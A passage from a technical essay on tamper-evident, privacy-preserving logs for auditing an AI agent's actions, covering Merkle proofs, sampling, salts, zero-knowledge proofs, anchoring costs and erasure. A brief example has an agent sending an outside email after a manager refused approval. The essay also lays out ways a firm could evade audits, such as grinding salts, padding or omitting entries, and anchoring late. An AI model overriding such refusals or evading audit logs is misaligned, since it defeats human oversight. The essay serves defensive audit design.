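   = (n−b)/n × (n−b−1)/(n−1) × ... × (n−b−k+1)/(n−k+1)
```

Each fraction in the second line is the chance that the next entry is clean, given that all the earlier ones were. For n = 17,600, the auditor needs the following number of openings for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one bad entry:

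| Bad entries | Openings needed | Proofs sent separately | Proofs that share hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,760 (10%) | 29 | 14 KB | about 8 KB |
| 176 (1%) | 296 | 142 KB | about 48 KB |
| 10 | 4,555 | 2.2 MB | about 210 KB |
| 1 | 16,720 | 8.0 MB | about 27 KB |

With one bad entry, the formula reduces to (n − k)/n, so a 95 per cent chance of finding it means opening 95 per cent of the record. The shared proof for 16,720 openings is smaller than the one for 296, because only 880 entries stay closed and the firm sends at most one hash for each. But the firm must also disclose the content of the 16,720 entries. At 2,000 bytes each, that is 33 MB, compared with 0.6 MB for the smaller sample.

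Reading the entries takes even longer. According to Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, reading through the Hugging Face attack at one action a minute would take twelve days without a break. At that pace, 296 entries take about five hours and 16,720 take more than eleven days.

Whether the number of openings must grow with the record depends on what the auditor wants to find. If 1 per cent of the entries are bad, 299 random openings give a 95 per cent chance of finding one, even in a record of a billion entries, and their proofs total less than 300 KB. Finding a single bad entry with the same probability requires opening 95 per cent of the record, or 950 million entries out of a billion.

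The calculation assumes the auditor recognises a bad entry when reading it. An auditor who overlooks half of them needs about 600 openings instead of 296. The calculation also treats the length of the record as fixed, although the firm decides what to log. If the firm adds 158,400 harmless status messages to its 17,600 entries, the 176 bad entries make up only 0.1 per cent of the total, and an auditor who opens 296 entries has a 26 per cent chance of finding a bad one. The auditor can avoid this by drawing a separate sample from each kind of entry, such as tool calls, provided the firm has labelled the entries honestly.

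Labels also help with rare events. An auditor looking for one forbidden email would do better to open every entry flagged as an outside email than to sample the whole record. It could then open 296 unflagged entries to test the flags. That test would probably reveal a firm that mislabels 1 per cent of its entries, but it would miss a single mislabelled entry about 98 per cent of the time.

### Who draws the sample, and when

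These probabilities don't hold if the firm picks the entries, since it would open only clean ones. The firm must also anchor its root before the auditor draws the positions. If it knew before anchoring that the auditor would open position 5, it could clean up r5 and leave the other entries alone.

If the firm can't or won't open a position the auditor draws, the auditor should count that entry as bad. Otherwise, the firm could delete or withhold any entry it doesn't want read.

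To let others confirm that the draw was fair, an auditor could compute the positions from a random number that a public source publishes after the witnesses have signed.

Computing the positions from the root avoids the wait for a random number, but it also lets the firm compute them before it sends the root to anyone. If the sample includes a bad entry, the firm can change one salt, which gives it a new root and a new sample, and try again. With 1 per cent of entries bad and 300 openings, a sample misses all the bad entries about 4.8 per cent of the time, so the firm would need about 21 attempts on average, which a laptop could make in a moment. Some zero-knowledge proofs choose positions this way, but their designers make the chance of a favourable sample so small that nobody could make enough attempts to find one.

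### Why storage audits need so few samples

Customers of cloud storage similarly want to verify that the provider still has their files without downloading everything. Malvai and colleagues describe two methods for this. Provable data possession lets the customer verify that the provider holds the data. Proofs of retrievability also show that the customer could get the whole file back.

If the provider has lost 1 per cent of a file's blocks, a block chosen at random has a 99 per cent chance of being intact. The chance that 460 such blocks are all intact is 0.99^460, or slightly under 1 per cent, so checking 460 blocks detects the loss with about 99 per cent probability. As with the firm's record, the number of blocks to check hardly depends on the size of the file.

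This sample would usually miss the loss of a single block. Storage systems can tolerate that because the customer can encode the file before uploading it. An erasure code might turn 10,000 blocks into 10,100 so that any 10,000 of them can rebuild the file. The provider would then have to lose at least 101 blocks, or 1 per cent of the total, before the customer permanently lost any data, and the sample will almost certainly detect a loss that large.

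The firm could encode its record in the same way to guard against entries going missing later, but this wouldn't help an auditor find a false entry. Suppose the firm falsely writes an inside address into r5 and then encodes all 17,600 entries. Every coded block will be intact, and any large enough set of them will rebuild the record exactly as the firm wrote it, including the false address.

A different kind of coding can expose a single violation. The firm encodes a proof that every entry obeys a rule, rather than the record itself, in a form called a probabilistically checkable proof. If even one entry breaks the rule, any attempt at such a proof contains errors in so many places that a small random sample is likely to hit one. In the method Christ and colleagues describe, the prover commits to the encoded proof with a Merkle tree, the verifier picks positions, and the prover opens them.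 This requires much more computing from the firm, and the rule has to be one that software can test. A rule against outside addresses would catch the original r5, but the version with the inside address would pass.

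## What do the proofs themselves reveal, and can that be reduced?

Suppose company policy requires a manager to approve or reject every outside email before the agent sends it, and the firm logs each decision as a separate entry. In the eight-entry record, r4 now reads either "approved: yes" or "approved: no", and r5 is still the email. When the auditor asks for r5, the firm sends it with h4, h67 and h0123 but withholds r4.

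The auditor can work out r4 anyway, by hashing both possible texts and comparing them with h4 (the values here are invented):

```
H(0x00 || "approved: yes")   =  9c41...
H(0x00 || "approved: no")    =  e07b...
h4, from the proof for r5    =  e07b...
```

The manager refused, and the agent sent the email regardless. A plain Merkle tree is binding, but it doesn't hide short or predictable entries.

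Hashes higher in the tree take more guesses, because the auditor has to guess every entry beneath them at once. If r6 and r7 could each take 1,000 values, h67 has a million possible inputs, which a laptop can try in seconds. Even a witness who holds only the root could reconstruct a record of eight yes-or-no entries in at most 256 guesses. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019) therefore assume that the hashed values have high entropy, meaning that nobody could list the likely ones.

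The usual repair is a salt:

```
h4 = H(0x00 || s4 || r4)
```

In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018) add a random 256-bit string, called a salt, to each message before hashing it. An auditor who receives h4 would then have to guess the salt s4 as well as r4, and s4 has 2^256 possible values. When the firm opens r5, it also sends s5, which does not help the auditor guess r4.

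Each leaf needs its own salt. If the whole record shared one salt, opening r5 would disclose it, and the auditor could go back to guessing r4. Salts also need a fixed length. Otherwise the firm could hash a salt followed by "not approved", and later claim that "not " was the end of the salt and the entry was just "approved". At 32 bytes each, the salts for a record of 17,600 entries take up 563 KB. The firm has to keep them, because it can't open an entry whose salt it has lost.

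### What salts leave visible

A salt protects only the text in its own leaf. If the inner nodes store attributes for searching, an inclusion proof reveals those attributes too. In a tree that stores the largest payment beneath each node, opening one entry reveals the largest payment in several other parts of the record. In the sum tree for the cryptocurrency exchange, Cleo received Dan's exact balance in her own proof.

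Openings also disclose positions. An auditor who has seen entries 120 and 450 knows that the firm logged 329 others between them. Each checkpoint gives the total number of entries, so a witness that receives one every five minutes can chart how busy the agent was. Longer intervals would make the chart less detailed, but would give the firm more time to rewrite entries before anchoring them. The firm could add dummy entries to keep the rate constant, although these would dilute any random sample the auditor draws.

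Frankle and colleagues, who designed a system for sealed court orders, were concerned about timing. In an area with little crime, news that a particular judge had approved surveillance could warn a criminal organisation. They suggested that a higher court publish the commitments for the judges below it, or that judges use group signatures, which show that some member of a group signed without showing which one. Their zero-knowledge proofs also reveal the length of the hidden message, unless the sender pads every message to the same length.

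Proofs of absence can disclose other people's names. To show that the agent never wrote to Fox, the firm opened the entries for Evans and Gupta. If the auditor next asks about a name just after Gupta, it learns about Khan, and a few more questions would reveal all eight recipients. A search tree has a similar problem. In Crosby and Wallach's design (*Super-Efficient Aggregating History-Independent Persistent Authenticated Dictionaries*, 2009), a proof of absence contains the whole search path, including the key at each node. With a million names in a balanced tree, each question could reveal about 20 of them.

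The shape of a search tree may also show the order in which names arrived. Crosby and Wallach avoid this with a treap. Each name is hashed to get a priority, and the name with the lowest priority goes at the top. Names earlier in the alphabet go to its left and later ones to its right, and the same rules arrange each side. The same set of names therefore always produces the same tree and the same root, whatever order they arrived in.

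A sparse Merkle tree places each name by its hash, so its proofs don't list neighbouring names. But the auditor can recognise the standard hashes of empty subtrees in the proof for Fox. Any other name that hashes into one of those subtrees is also absent, so the auditor could check every name in a telephone directory against that one proof.

### Hiding the names in a directory

To stop the auditor from testing names, the firm could compute each position from the name and a secret salt. But then the auditor couldn't tell where Fox belonged, so the firm could claim any empty leaf was Fox's.

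A verifiable random function solves both problems. It works like a hash function with a secret key. Only the firm can compute the output for a name, but it can prove to anyone that the output is correct, and each name has only one output that passes the check. One way to build such a function is to use a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature per message:

```
σ         =  the firm's signature on "Fox"
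position  =  H(σ)
```

The firm sends σ with the proof that this position is empty. The auditor checks σ with the firm's public key, hashes σ, and follows the resulting bits down the tree. Without the secret key, the auditor can't work out where Khan or Lopez would be, so it has to ask the firm about each name. The firm can count the questions and refuse to answer too many.

Many ordinary signature schemes are unsuitable because they allow several valid signatures on the same message. Fox could then have two positions, one full and one empty. The scheme has to allow only one valid signature per message, even if the firm chose its key dishonestly. The secret key also needs long-term protection, since anyone who obtains it can test names against every old proof.

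### Opening part of an entry

The auditor may need to know who received an email without reading it. The firm can allow for this by committing to each field separately:

```
f1 = H(salt1 || "time: 10:02")
f2 = H(salt2 || "recipient: the supplier")
f3 = H(salt3 || "attachment: none")
f4 = H(salt4 || "text: ...")
h5 = H(0x00 || f1 || f2 || f3 || f4)
```

To disclose only the recipient, the firm sends that field with salt2, the hashes f1, f3 and f4, and the usual inclusion proof. The auditor computes f2, then h5, and continues up to the root. Each field needs a salt because a single field is easier to guess than a whole entry. Each field's hash should also cover the field's name, so that the firm can't pass off the sender's address as the recipient's.

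*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes something similar for AI agents. All of an agent's tool calls pass through a proxy, which checks them against a signed authorisation and logs the decision. The log replaces sensitive values with hash commitments, which keeps personal data out of the log but lets the firm disclose the values later if someone has stored them elsewhere. Racioppi is still building the system and has published a plan for testing it, but no measurements.

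Disclosing fields one at a time makes it easier to mislead an auditor. The firm could show that an email went to the supplier and withhold the field that lists a blind copy to Fox. The auditor should therefore decide which fields it needs before the firm learns which entries it must open.

### One key per entry

The firm could instead encrypt each entry under a separate key, give the auditor all the encrypted entries, and open r5 by releasing its key, k5. The firm can't lose the encrypted text because the auditor holds it, but the firm can still destroy the key.

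Encryption alone doesn't commit the audited party to a single original text. With some common encryption methods, someone who chooses two keys in advance can construct an encrypted text that decrypts to a different message under each key. The leaf should therefore also include a salted hash of the original text.

To avoid storing thousands of keys, the firm can derive them from one master key, K, using a tree of the same shape as the Merkle tree:

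```
K4567 = H(K || 1)
K45   = H(K4567 || 0)
k4    = H(K45 || 0)
k5    = H(K45 || 1)
```

Nobody can work backwards from k5 to its parent key K45, so releasing k5 opens only record r5. If the auditor is entitled to records r4 through r7, the firm can release K4567, and the auditor can derive k4 through k7 from it.

This becomes a problem if a court orders the firm to hand over a higher-level key. K45 would open the manager's ruling as well as the email, and K would open the entire record, along with any later entries that use keys from the same tree. The firm can't take back a key once somebody has copied it. If the firm also derives its salts from a master key, anyone who receives that key could again guess short entries.

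Choosing every key independently at random removes the higher-level keys. The keys for 17,600 entries would take up only 563 KB. But encrypting the list of keys under a single master key recreates the problem, because a court could demand both the master key and the list. Using a separate master key for each day or client would limit how much one order could expose.

### Proving a rule without opening the entries

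Every method so far discloses at least part of an entry. A zero-knowledge proof can show that all the entries obey a rule without opening any of them. For the eight-entry record, the firm would prove the following:

```
public:    the root, the number of entries, and rule P
private:   r0 to r7 and their salts
claim:     the private values produce this root,
           and each of r0 to r7 obeys P
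```

Both halves of the claim are necessary, because without the first, the firm could invent eight harmless entries and prove that they obeyed P. The firm's software turns the whole claim, including every hash, into a large set of equations and proves that the firm knows a solution. The firm can always produce a valid proof if the claim is true, but has only a negligible chance of doing so if it is false. The auditor learns nothing about the entries except that the claim is true.

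*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) applied this approach to machine learning with a system called ZkAudit. A developer publishes hashes of its training data and of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. It then proves that training on that data produced those weights. A user can then submit an audit function, and the developer returns its output with a proof that the function used the committed data and weights. The user learns the output and the model's architecture, but not the data or the weights. ZkAudit doesn't protect against manipulation of the training data beforehand. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) groups ZkAudit with Confidential-PROFITT, a method for proving that a developer trained a decision tree under fairness constraints.

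*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) presents a proof of concept that uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that an agent's specific request satisfied a policy, while keeping some of the details private. The auditor would want such a proof for every entry in the record.

Although each answer may disclose only one bit, an auditor can learn a lot by asking many questions. An auditor who can ask whether a payment exceeds a limit, and choose a new limit each time, needs only 32 questions to find any amount between 0 and about four billion. The two sides therefore need to agree on the questions as well as the rule.

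### What such proofs cost

For limits on amounts, the proofs are already cheap. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, built a system in which one AI agent proves to another that a client's order is within a limit, without revealing its size. It uses Pedersen commitments, which combine two fixed points on an elliptic curve, G and H:

```
C = vG + rH
```

Here v is the amount and r is a random number used as the salt. Anyone can calculate limit × G − C, which is a commitment to the limit minus v. The agent proves that this hidden difference lies between 0 and 2^32 − 1. If the order were over the limit, the difference would be negative and the proof would fail.

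The table compares Gopalakrishna's measurements, made on one ordinary virtual processor, with those of Frankle and colleagues on a 16-core computer in 2018.

| What the proof shows | Time to make | Time to check | Size | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An amount is within a limit | 6.2 ms | 1.0 ms | 608 bytes | Gopalakrishna |
| Sixteen amounts are within range | About 173 ms | About half as long as sixteen separate checks | 928 bytes | Gopalakrishna |
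| Two commitments hold the same message | Seconds or longer, depending on message length | A few milliseconds | 287 bytes | Frankle and colleagues |
| A commitment holds the same message as one of 1,000 others | Up to a couple of minutes | 338 ms for the longest messages | 287 bytes | Frankle and colleagues |

None of these measurements covers a whole record, but they allow a rough estimate. Suppose each of the firm's 17,600 leaves contains a Pedersen commitment to the amount paid, or to zero if there was no payment, together with a salted hash of everything else. The firm sends all the commitments and hashes, about 1.1 MB, and the auditor rebuilds the root from them. The firm then proves that the amounts are within the limit, sixteen entries at a time. At Gopalakrishna's speed, the 1,100 proofs would take a little over three minutes to make and add another 1 MB to what the firm sends. The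 auditor could then be sure that no payment in the record exceeded the limit, without seeing any of the amounts.

A rule about the text of the entries takes far more computation to prove, because the proof has to cover the hashing of that text. Frankle and colleagues tested messages of up to about 1,200 bytes. Their slower proofs hashed two messages of that length and took up to a couple of minutes. A record of 17,600 entries of 2,000 bytes each would require roughly 15,000 times as much hashing, which would take about three weeks at the 2018 speed. Frankle and colleagues used SHA-256 because it is common, and noted that other hash functions may suit these proofs better. The firm could also use newer software and make a separate proof for each part of the tree.

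*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) tested zero-knowledge proofs for auditing AI systems and recommends them for audits on request. For systems that produce a fast, continuous stream of results, it recommends verifying a sample instead, or using secure hardware where the parties trust it.

Proving compliance with some rules is still impractical. A rule such as "no email misleads its recipient" might need a language model to judge each email, and the proof would then have to cover the model's calculations. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes such proofs as computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters.

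Faster proofs still cannot detect entries omitted from the record, a limit Zhao also showed for signatures and checkpoints. If the firm left r5 out, it can truthfully prove that no committed entry is an outside email. False entries that obey the rule also pass, and the auditor can no longer notice contradictions between entries unless the rule tests for them.

Gopalakrishna considers this gap between the committed value and its source a more serious limitation than the resources the proofs require. He proposes having secure hardware certify which program read the value and tying that certificate to the proof, but has tested this only with a mock certifying authority. The certificate would help if the firm altered a value on its way into the commitment, but not if the original system had never recorded the event.

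### Secret rules and sealed court orders

These methods suit organisations that must keep their records secret but still answer to the public. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) discusses government agencies that use software to make decisions. A tax authority, for example, can't publish its rule for choosing whom to audit, because tax cheats would adapt to it.

An agency commits to its rule before it knows whose cases will come up. For each decision, it also commits to the inputs and the outcome, and publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the rule produces that outcome from those inputs. People can then check that the agency applied the same rule to everyone, even though they can't see the rule. If somebody challenges a decision, a court can order the agency to open the commitments.

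The agency might publish a meaningless commitment that it can never open, or destroy the information needed to open a real one. Kroll and colleagues suggest that a court could then assume the contents were unfavorable to the agency, much as US courts may when a party deliberately destroys electronic evidence. Requiring a zero-knowledge proof that the agency knows the contents would expose a meaningless commitment at the start.

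When a decision involves chance, as in the lottery for US visas, an official could keep rerunning the software until a favoured applicant won. To prevent this, the software can derive all its random choices from a single starting number that combines a value the applicant supplied, a value the agency committed to earlier, and an identifier for the applicant that is hard to change.

In *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, Goldwasser and Park proposed using zero-knowledge proofs to show that officials' recorded actions were consistent with the law even when the law itself is secret. Frankle and colleagues then designed and tested a system for court orders that require US technology companies to hand over users' data. Google alone received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement agencies in 2016. Judges often seal the court orders to protect an investigation, and many stay sealed because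 the courts forget about them.

Under the proposed system, a judge who issues an order posts a commitment to it on a public ledger, along with the date the seal expires. The law enforcement agency posts a commitment to its request for data, with a proof that the request matches the order. The company does the same for the data it hands over. Once the seal expires, the public can demand that the judge open the original commitment.

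A proof that a request matches a particular order reveals which judge authorised it, and when. The agency can instead prove that the request matches one of up to 1,000 recent orders, which takes longer but hides which one. Courts can also publish totals without disclosing individual judges' figures. Each judge splits a number into twelve random-looking shares and sends one to each of twelve higher courts, which jointly calculate the sum. In a simulation, the calculation took less than 20 seconds for 1,000 judges.

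Like polynomial commitments, these proofs depend on a setup secret that somebody must destroy. Frankle and colleagues proposed that several courts and other institutions generate the secret jointly, which is safe as long as at least one of them is honest and destroys its share.

Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone can't force anyone to log what really happened. If the agency posts one request and sends the company another, the company can see the difference and tell the judge. But if the agency and the company collude, they can leave both the request and the response off the ledger.

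### Opening a weapons declaration in stages

Philippe and colleagues designed their escrow for negotiations over North Korea's nuclear weapons. The United States wanted a full list of weapons sites at the start, but North Korea feared that it would serve as a target map if the talks failed. Under the proposal, North Korea would first hand over only the root of a Merkle tree, then open the leaves one by one as the talks progressed.

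The tree has a leaf for each of the 151,200 points on a map grid, spaced one minute of latitude or longitude apart. Perhaps 100 to 200 of these points would contain sites. Each leaf holds a commitment either to a description of a site or to the absence of one. The coordinates determine the leaf, so North Korea can prove that it declared no site at a given point without revealing any neighbouring sites.

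A site's description has two levels. The first contains the facility's type, coordinates and status, and a hash of the second, which lists the warheads, missiles and nuclear material. North Korea could therefore disclose a site's location months before its contents. The first level also includes a random number from the inspectors, which shows that North Korea made the commitment after receiving it. An auditor could use the same method to show that a firm hadn't prepared its record in advance.

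Inspections test whether the declaration is true. Philippe and colleagues note that the United States would gain more confidence by choosing sites at random, while North Korea might prefer to start with sites that are already known or less sensitive. If the United States suspects activity somewhere else, it can supply the coordinates and ask North Korea to open that leaf. Inspectors can visit the site later if it is in the declaration; otherwise, a special inspection has to show that nothing forbidden is happening there. The risk of such an inspection gives North Korea a reason to declare everything at the start. An auditor of an AI agent can't visit an unlogged email and would need some other trace of it.

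*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) extends the idea from sites to individual warheads. Each warhead has a cryptographic "Warhead Passport", and zero-knowledge proofs show that a country is complying with a treaty's limits without revealing its warhead data. The scheme is meant to cover the shorter-range weapons that past treaties left outside formal verification.

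## What does a verifiable log give up in speed, deletion and reliability?

Until the firm sends out a root that covers r5, it can rewrite the entry without anyone noticing. Sending roots more often shortens this period, but the firm has to compute and anchor each one.

### How often should the firm anchor?

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the overhead with their Agent Flight Recorder, which logs an agent's tool calls and places roots on a blockchain. Each event has eight fields: the action the model proposed, the policy checks on it, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the material the agent had read, the software versions in use, and who delegated the task. The system keeps the full event in a separate store and builds the tree over a shorter record containing a sequence number, the time, the tool's name and a hash of the full event.

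Each record also contains the hash of the one before it. After a set number of events, usually 100 in the tests, the recorder builds a Merkle tree over the batch. It then combines the tree's root, M, with the value it anchored for the previous batch:

```
R0 = H(M0 || 32 zero bytes)
R1 = H(M1 || R0)
R2 = H(M2 || R1)
```

Only R goes on the blockchain. If somebody deletes a whole batch, the next R no longer follows from the one before.

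The tests used a simulated agent that made as many as 10,000 calls to eight kinds of tool, with 30 runs for each speed measurement. The researchers compared five configurations, each adding a layer to the one before. To test tamper detection, they altered a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two.

| Configuration | What it adds | Median time per event | Bytes per event | Edits found | Deletions found | Forks found |
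|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Plain text log | 20.3 µs | 272 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Schema | The eight fields, in a fixed binary format | 6.0 µs | 476 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Chain | A hash of the previous record | 48.2 µs | 477 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Merkle | A tree over each batch | 48.8 µs | 512 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Full | Roots on a blockchain | 47.6 µs | 512 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

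The full system takes a total of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. The paper presents these totals as what the system adds, but the increase over plain logging was about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. The chain and the trees account for 36 of those bytes. The rest come from the new fields and format, which also make the log easier to search. A text search of the plain log for policy checks returned 79 matches, of which one was relevant, while a search on the right field returned only that one.

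About one event in a hundred takes much longer, because it closes a batch and the recorder has to build the tree and sign a blockchain transaction. These steps took around 30 milliseconds, although a firm could do them in the background. The team also replayed 38 events from real coding sessions, and the full system added about 14 microseconds to the median.

The trees caught the changes to the final event, which no later link in the chain covered, but neither layer detected a fork, in which somebody rewrites the history from some point onwards and recalculates every later hash. The firm's overnight rewrite of r5 was a fork, and an auditor can detect it only by comparing it with a root that the firm couldn't change. The perfect score for catching edits without anchoring therefore assumes that the culprit leaves the stored hashes alone. The tampering tests were also single runs at ten positions,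 so they confirm that the software works as designed but don't show how often it would catch a real culprit.

To estimate the cost of anchoring, the team sent 100 transactions to a test network and measured the computation each one used. They then assumed typical fees for Ethereum and for a rollup, a cheaper network that settles its transactions on Ethereum in bulk. The table gives the projected cost for 100,000 events.

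| Events per root | Exposure time at one event a second | Roots | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a rollup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | 10,000 | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 50 | 50 seconds | 2,000 | $13,770 | $4.59 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | 1,000 | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 500 | About 8 minutes | 200 | $1,377 | $0.46 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | 100 | $689 | $0.23 |

Halving the exposure time doubles the cost. On a rollup, the cost is low enough that a firm would struggle to justify long gaps between commitments, provided fees stay near the assumed level.

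Real agents produce events more slowly than one a second. The 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack took five days, or one every 25 seconds on average, so a batch of 100 would have taken about 41 minutes to fill. A firm can fix its exposure time by anchoring a root at regular intervals instead of waiting for a batch to fill. Anchoring one root a minute for five days would take 7,200 roots and cost about $17 on a rollup or nearly $50,000 on Ethereum.

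The firm might also anchor late, either because the blockchain is unavailable or because the firm wants more time to edit. The agent keeps working in the meantime. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that someone outside the firm has to watch for late roots. They also suggest larger batches when fees rise, which would give an excuse for delay to a firm with something to hide.

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) didn't measure alternatives to blockchain anchoring, such as timestamps or witnesses, but notes that they may offer similar properties under different trust assumptions. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that only a blockchain spares the two sides of a dispute from having to agree in advance on whom to trust. A verifier still has to learn which blockchain account belongs to the firm, and in their design the firm supplies this information separately.

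The design is explicitly not meant to provide completeness. Like Bitcoin's, it also duplicates the last leaf when a batch has an odd number of events, although a careful verifier could notice the repeat from the sequence numbers.

Computing roots frequently can also take a lot of processing time. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (Yağız, Horasan and Yurttakal, 2026) reports tests of a log for small networked devices that doesn't use a blockchain and relies on the root being stored somewhere safe. The log processed more than 130,000 entries a second on a workstation, but it rebuilds the whole tree after each batch, so every new root takes longer than the last. Crosby and Wallach's history tree avoids this by never recalculating a full subtree.

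### Should the agent wait for its entry?

The agent might send the outside email while r5 is still in the computer's memory, waiting for the logging software to write it to disk. If the machine crashes then, the email has gone out but its log entry is lost. The firm could make the agent wait until the entry is on disk, but this slows every action. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, argues that no cryptography removes this choice between speed and a log that survives crashes.

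Beshane built a prototype that checks each AI request against a policy, logs the decision and returns a signed receipt that records whether the log entry had reached storage. In the fastest logging mode, the operating system may still be holding the entry in memory when the software sends the receipt, so the receipt marks the entry as not durable. In the slower modes, the software sends the receipt only after the operating system reports that the entry has reached storage.

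| What the caller waits for | Median wait | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| The policy decision, with no entry | 0.9 µs | 1.7 million |
| A signed receipt, with the entry possibly still in memory | 142 µs | 27,193 |
| A signed receipt, with the entry in storage | 16.0 ms | About 242 |

These results come from one Apple computer handling four requests at a time. Much of the 16 milliseconds was spent queueing, because the prototype stores entries one by one to keep them in order. With a single request at a time, the wait was about 4 milliseconds, so an agent taking 17,600 actions one after another would lose about 70 seconds. That is a small delay for one agent working over five days, but thousands of agents sharing a log could soon exceed 242 entries a second.

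The stored entry is still on only one machine, so it will be lost if the disk is destroyed, and somebody could replace the whole log with an older copy. If the prototype fails to write an entry, it stops accepting requests rather than leave a gap in the sequence. An agent that depended on it would have to stop when the disk filled up.

An entry written before an email goes out can record the decision to send it, but not whether sending succeeded. A Flight Recorder event includes the effects of the action, so the recorder can't complete the event until the action is over, and a crash before the recorder finishes could lose it. A firm can reduce this risk by writing one entry before the action and another after it.

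An action can also go unlogged without a crash. Google Trust Services' *Missing authorization audit log entry for certificate issuance* (2025) describes a rare software condition in which the company issued a certificate without logging one of the required events. The company's auditing tool detected the omission, and the company revoked the certificate. The omission was detectable because the certificate itself was evidence that an entry was missing, but many of an agent's actions would leave no such evidence.

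Certificate log operators have faced the same choice for years, because they traditionally promise to include a certificate and add it later. Let's Encrypt's *Introducing Sunlight, a CT implementation built for scalability* (2024) mentions several incidents and near misses in which a log stopped working before adding certificates that had been promised inclusion. Cloudflare, which has built its own certificate log, calls such broken promises "perhaps the greatest risk" to a log's integrity.

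In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Andrew Ayer, who runs the log-monitoring service Cert Spotter, counted 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, of which 16 were fatal to the log. Six happened because the log accepted certificates before merging them into its tree, and he suspected the same cause in four more. In March 2025, for example, a database behind DigiCert's Nessie 2025 log became overloaded. Blevins (2025), in *DigiCert working to address log issues*, reported that entries appeared to be missing and recommended retiring the log.

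Ayer advises withholding the receipt until the log has signed and stored a new root. Sunlight, a newer design for certificate logs, does this by collecting submissions for up to a second, adding them to the tree together, and only then returning the receipts. Valsorda (2024), in *The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API*, put the average wait at 0.7 seconds and the longest at 1.5 seconds. Let's Encrypt's *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (2025) reported after a year of trials that a single server comfortably handled all the new entries for each log.

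Sunlight gives up some availability in return. Valsorda acknowledged that a log running on one server will be offline more often than one spread over several, but certification authorities can submit to another log in the meantime. A firm with only one log for its agent would have to stop the agent during an outage or let it act unrecorded.

The agent could also wait to act until the firm has anchored the entry. Each such action would need its own root, which at the fees above would cost $6.89 on Ethereum or about a quarter of a cent on a rollup, and the network would have to confirm it before the agent could act. For most actions, storing the entry locally and anchoring every minute is probably enough. Waiting makes more sense before something irreversible, such as a large payment.

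### Erasing an entry that the root still covers

Suppose r5 includes a customer's name, and the customer asks the firm to delete it. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to deletion in many circumstances. The firm can't take r5 out of the tree without changing the root. It can delete the text and keep h5, so the proofs for the other seven entries still work, but h5 may itself count as personal data.

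The most detailed official guidance is EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). The EDPB, or European Data Protection Board, brings together Europe's privacy regulators. Its guidelines concern blockchains, and parts of them exclude a blockchain that one organisation runs for itself, so they apply to a private log only by analogy. They discuss these ways to avoid leaving readable data on a blockchain:

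- The firm can encrypt the data and later destroy the key. The text then stays unreadable until somebody breaks the encryption or finds a copy of the key. Until then it is still personal data.
- The firm can publish only a salted hash. While the firm keeps the original text and the salt, the hash is personal data too. Once it deletes both, nobody should be able to link the hash to the person, provided the salt was long and random and never leaked. The EDPB considers unsalted hashes generally insufficient on a public blockchain.
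- The firm can publish a perfectly hiding commitment, which reveals nothing even to someone with unlimited computing power. Once the firm deletes the data and the random value that opens the commitment, the EDPB regards what remains as "useless".

The salted leaves described earlier are not perfectly hiding, since someone with unlimited computing power could try every salt. Pedersen commitments are perfectly hiding, but someone with a large quantum computer could open one to a different value. A firm that chooses them for erasure may therefore weaken its evidence in the long run.

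It is still unclear whether deleting the text and salt satisfies the law. The EDPB prefers commitments and keyed hashes to readable data, but the same guidelines advise against putting hashed personal data on a blockchain. The EDPB also does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse for failing to comply. Some respondents to the public consultation asked it to recognise particular cryptographic methods as fully compliant, but the EDPB (2026) declined in its consultation report.

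The answer also depends on whether anyone could still identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. Someone with the mail server's logs might be able to do so from the time of the email and the name of the tool. According to Gornitzky's *EDPB Publishes New Guidance on Blockchain, Anonymisation and Web Scraping for AI* (2026), the regulators' separate guidelines on anonymisation were still a draft in August. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore offer key destruction as a practical mechanism, without claiming that it meets the GDPR.

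A firm using the Flight Recorder can recalculate an event's key after deleting it, because the system derives each event's key from a key for its batch, and the batch key from a master secret. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that the firm must destroy or replace the batch key, which affects every other event in the batch. Anyone with the master secret can regenerate the batch key, so the firm would have to deal with that secret too. Using an independent random key for each entry avoids this problem. Neither method removes copies that an auditor has already decrypted.

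Effective erasure also removes evidence. The EDPB expects that a transaction made anonymous in this way will usually no longer serve its original purpose and will remain only to support the integrity of other transactions. An auditor can still count the erased positions and ask for the request behind each one. The customer can confirm having made the request, whereas most of the firm's records involve no outsider who could confirm them.

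### A root without its contents

If the firm loses r5 by accident, the root still proves that something was committed at that position, but not what it was. Losing the hashes as well does more damage. Suppose a disk failure destroys r5 and h5, and the firm never stored the inner nodes because it could always recalculate them. It now can't compute h45, h4567 or anything else that depends on h5:

```
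proof for r4:   h5 (lost), h67, h0123
proof for r6:   h7, h45 (lost), h0123
proof for r0:   h1, h23, h4567 (lost)
```

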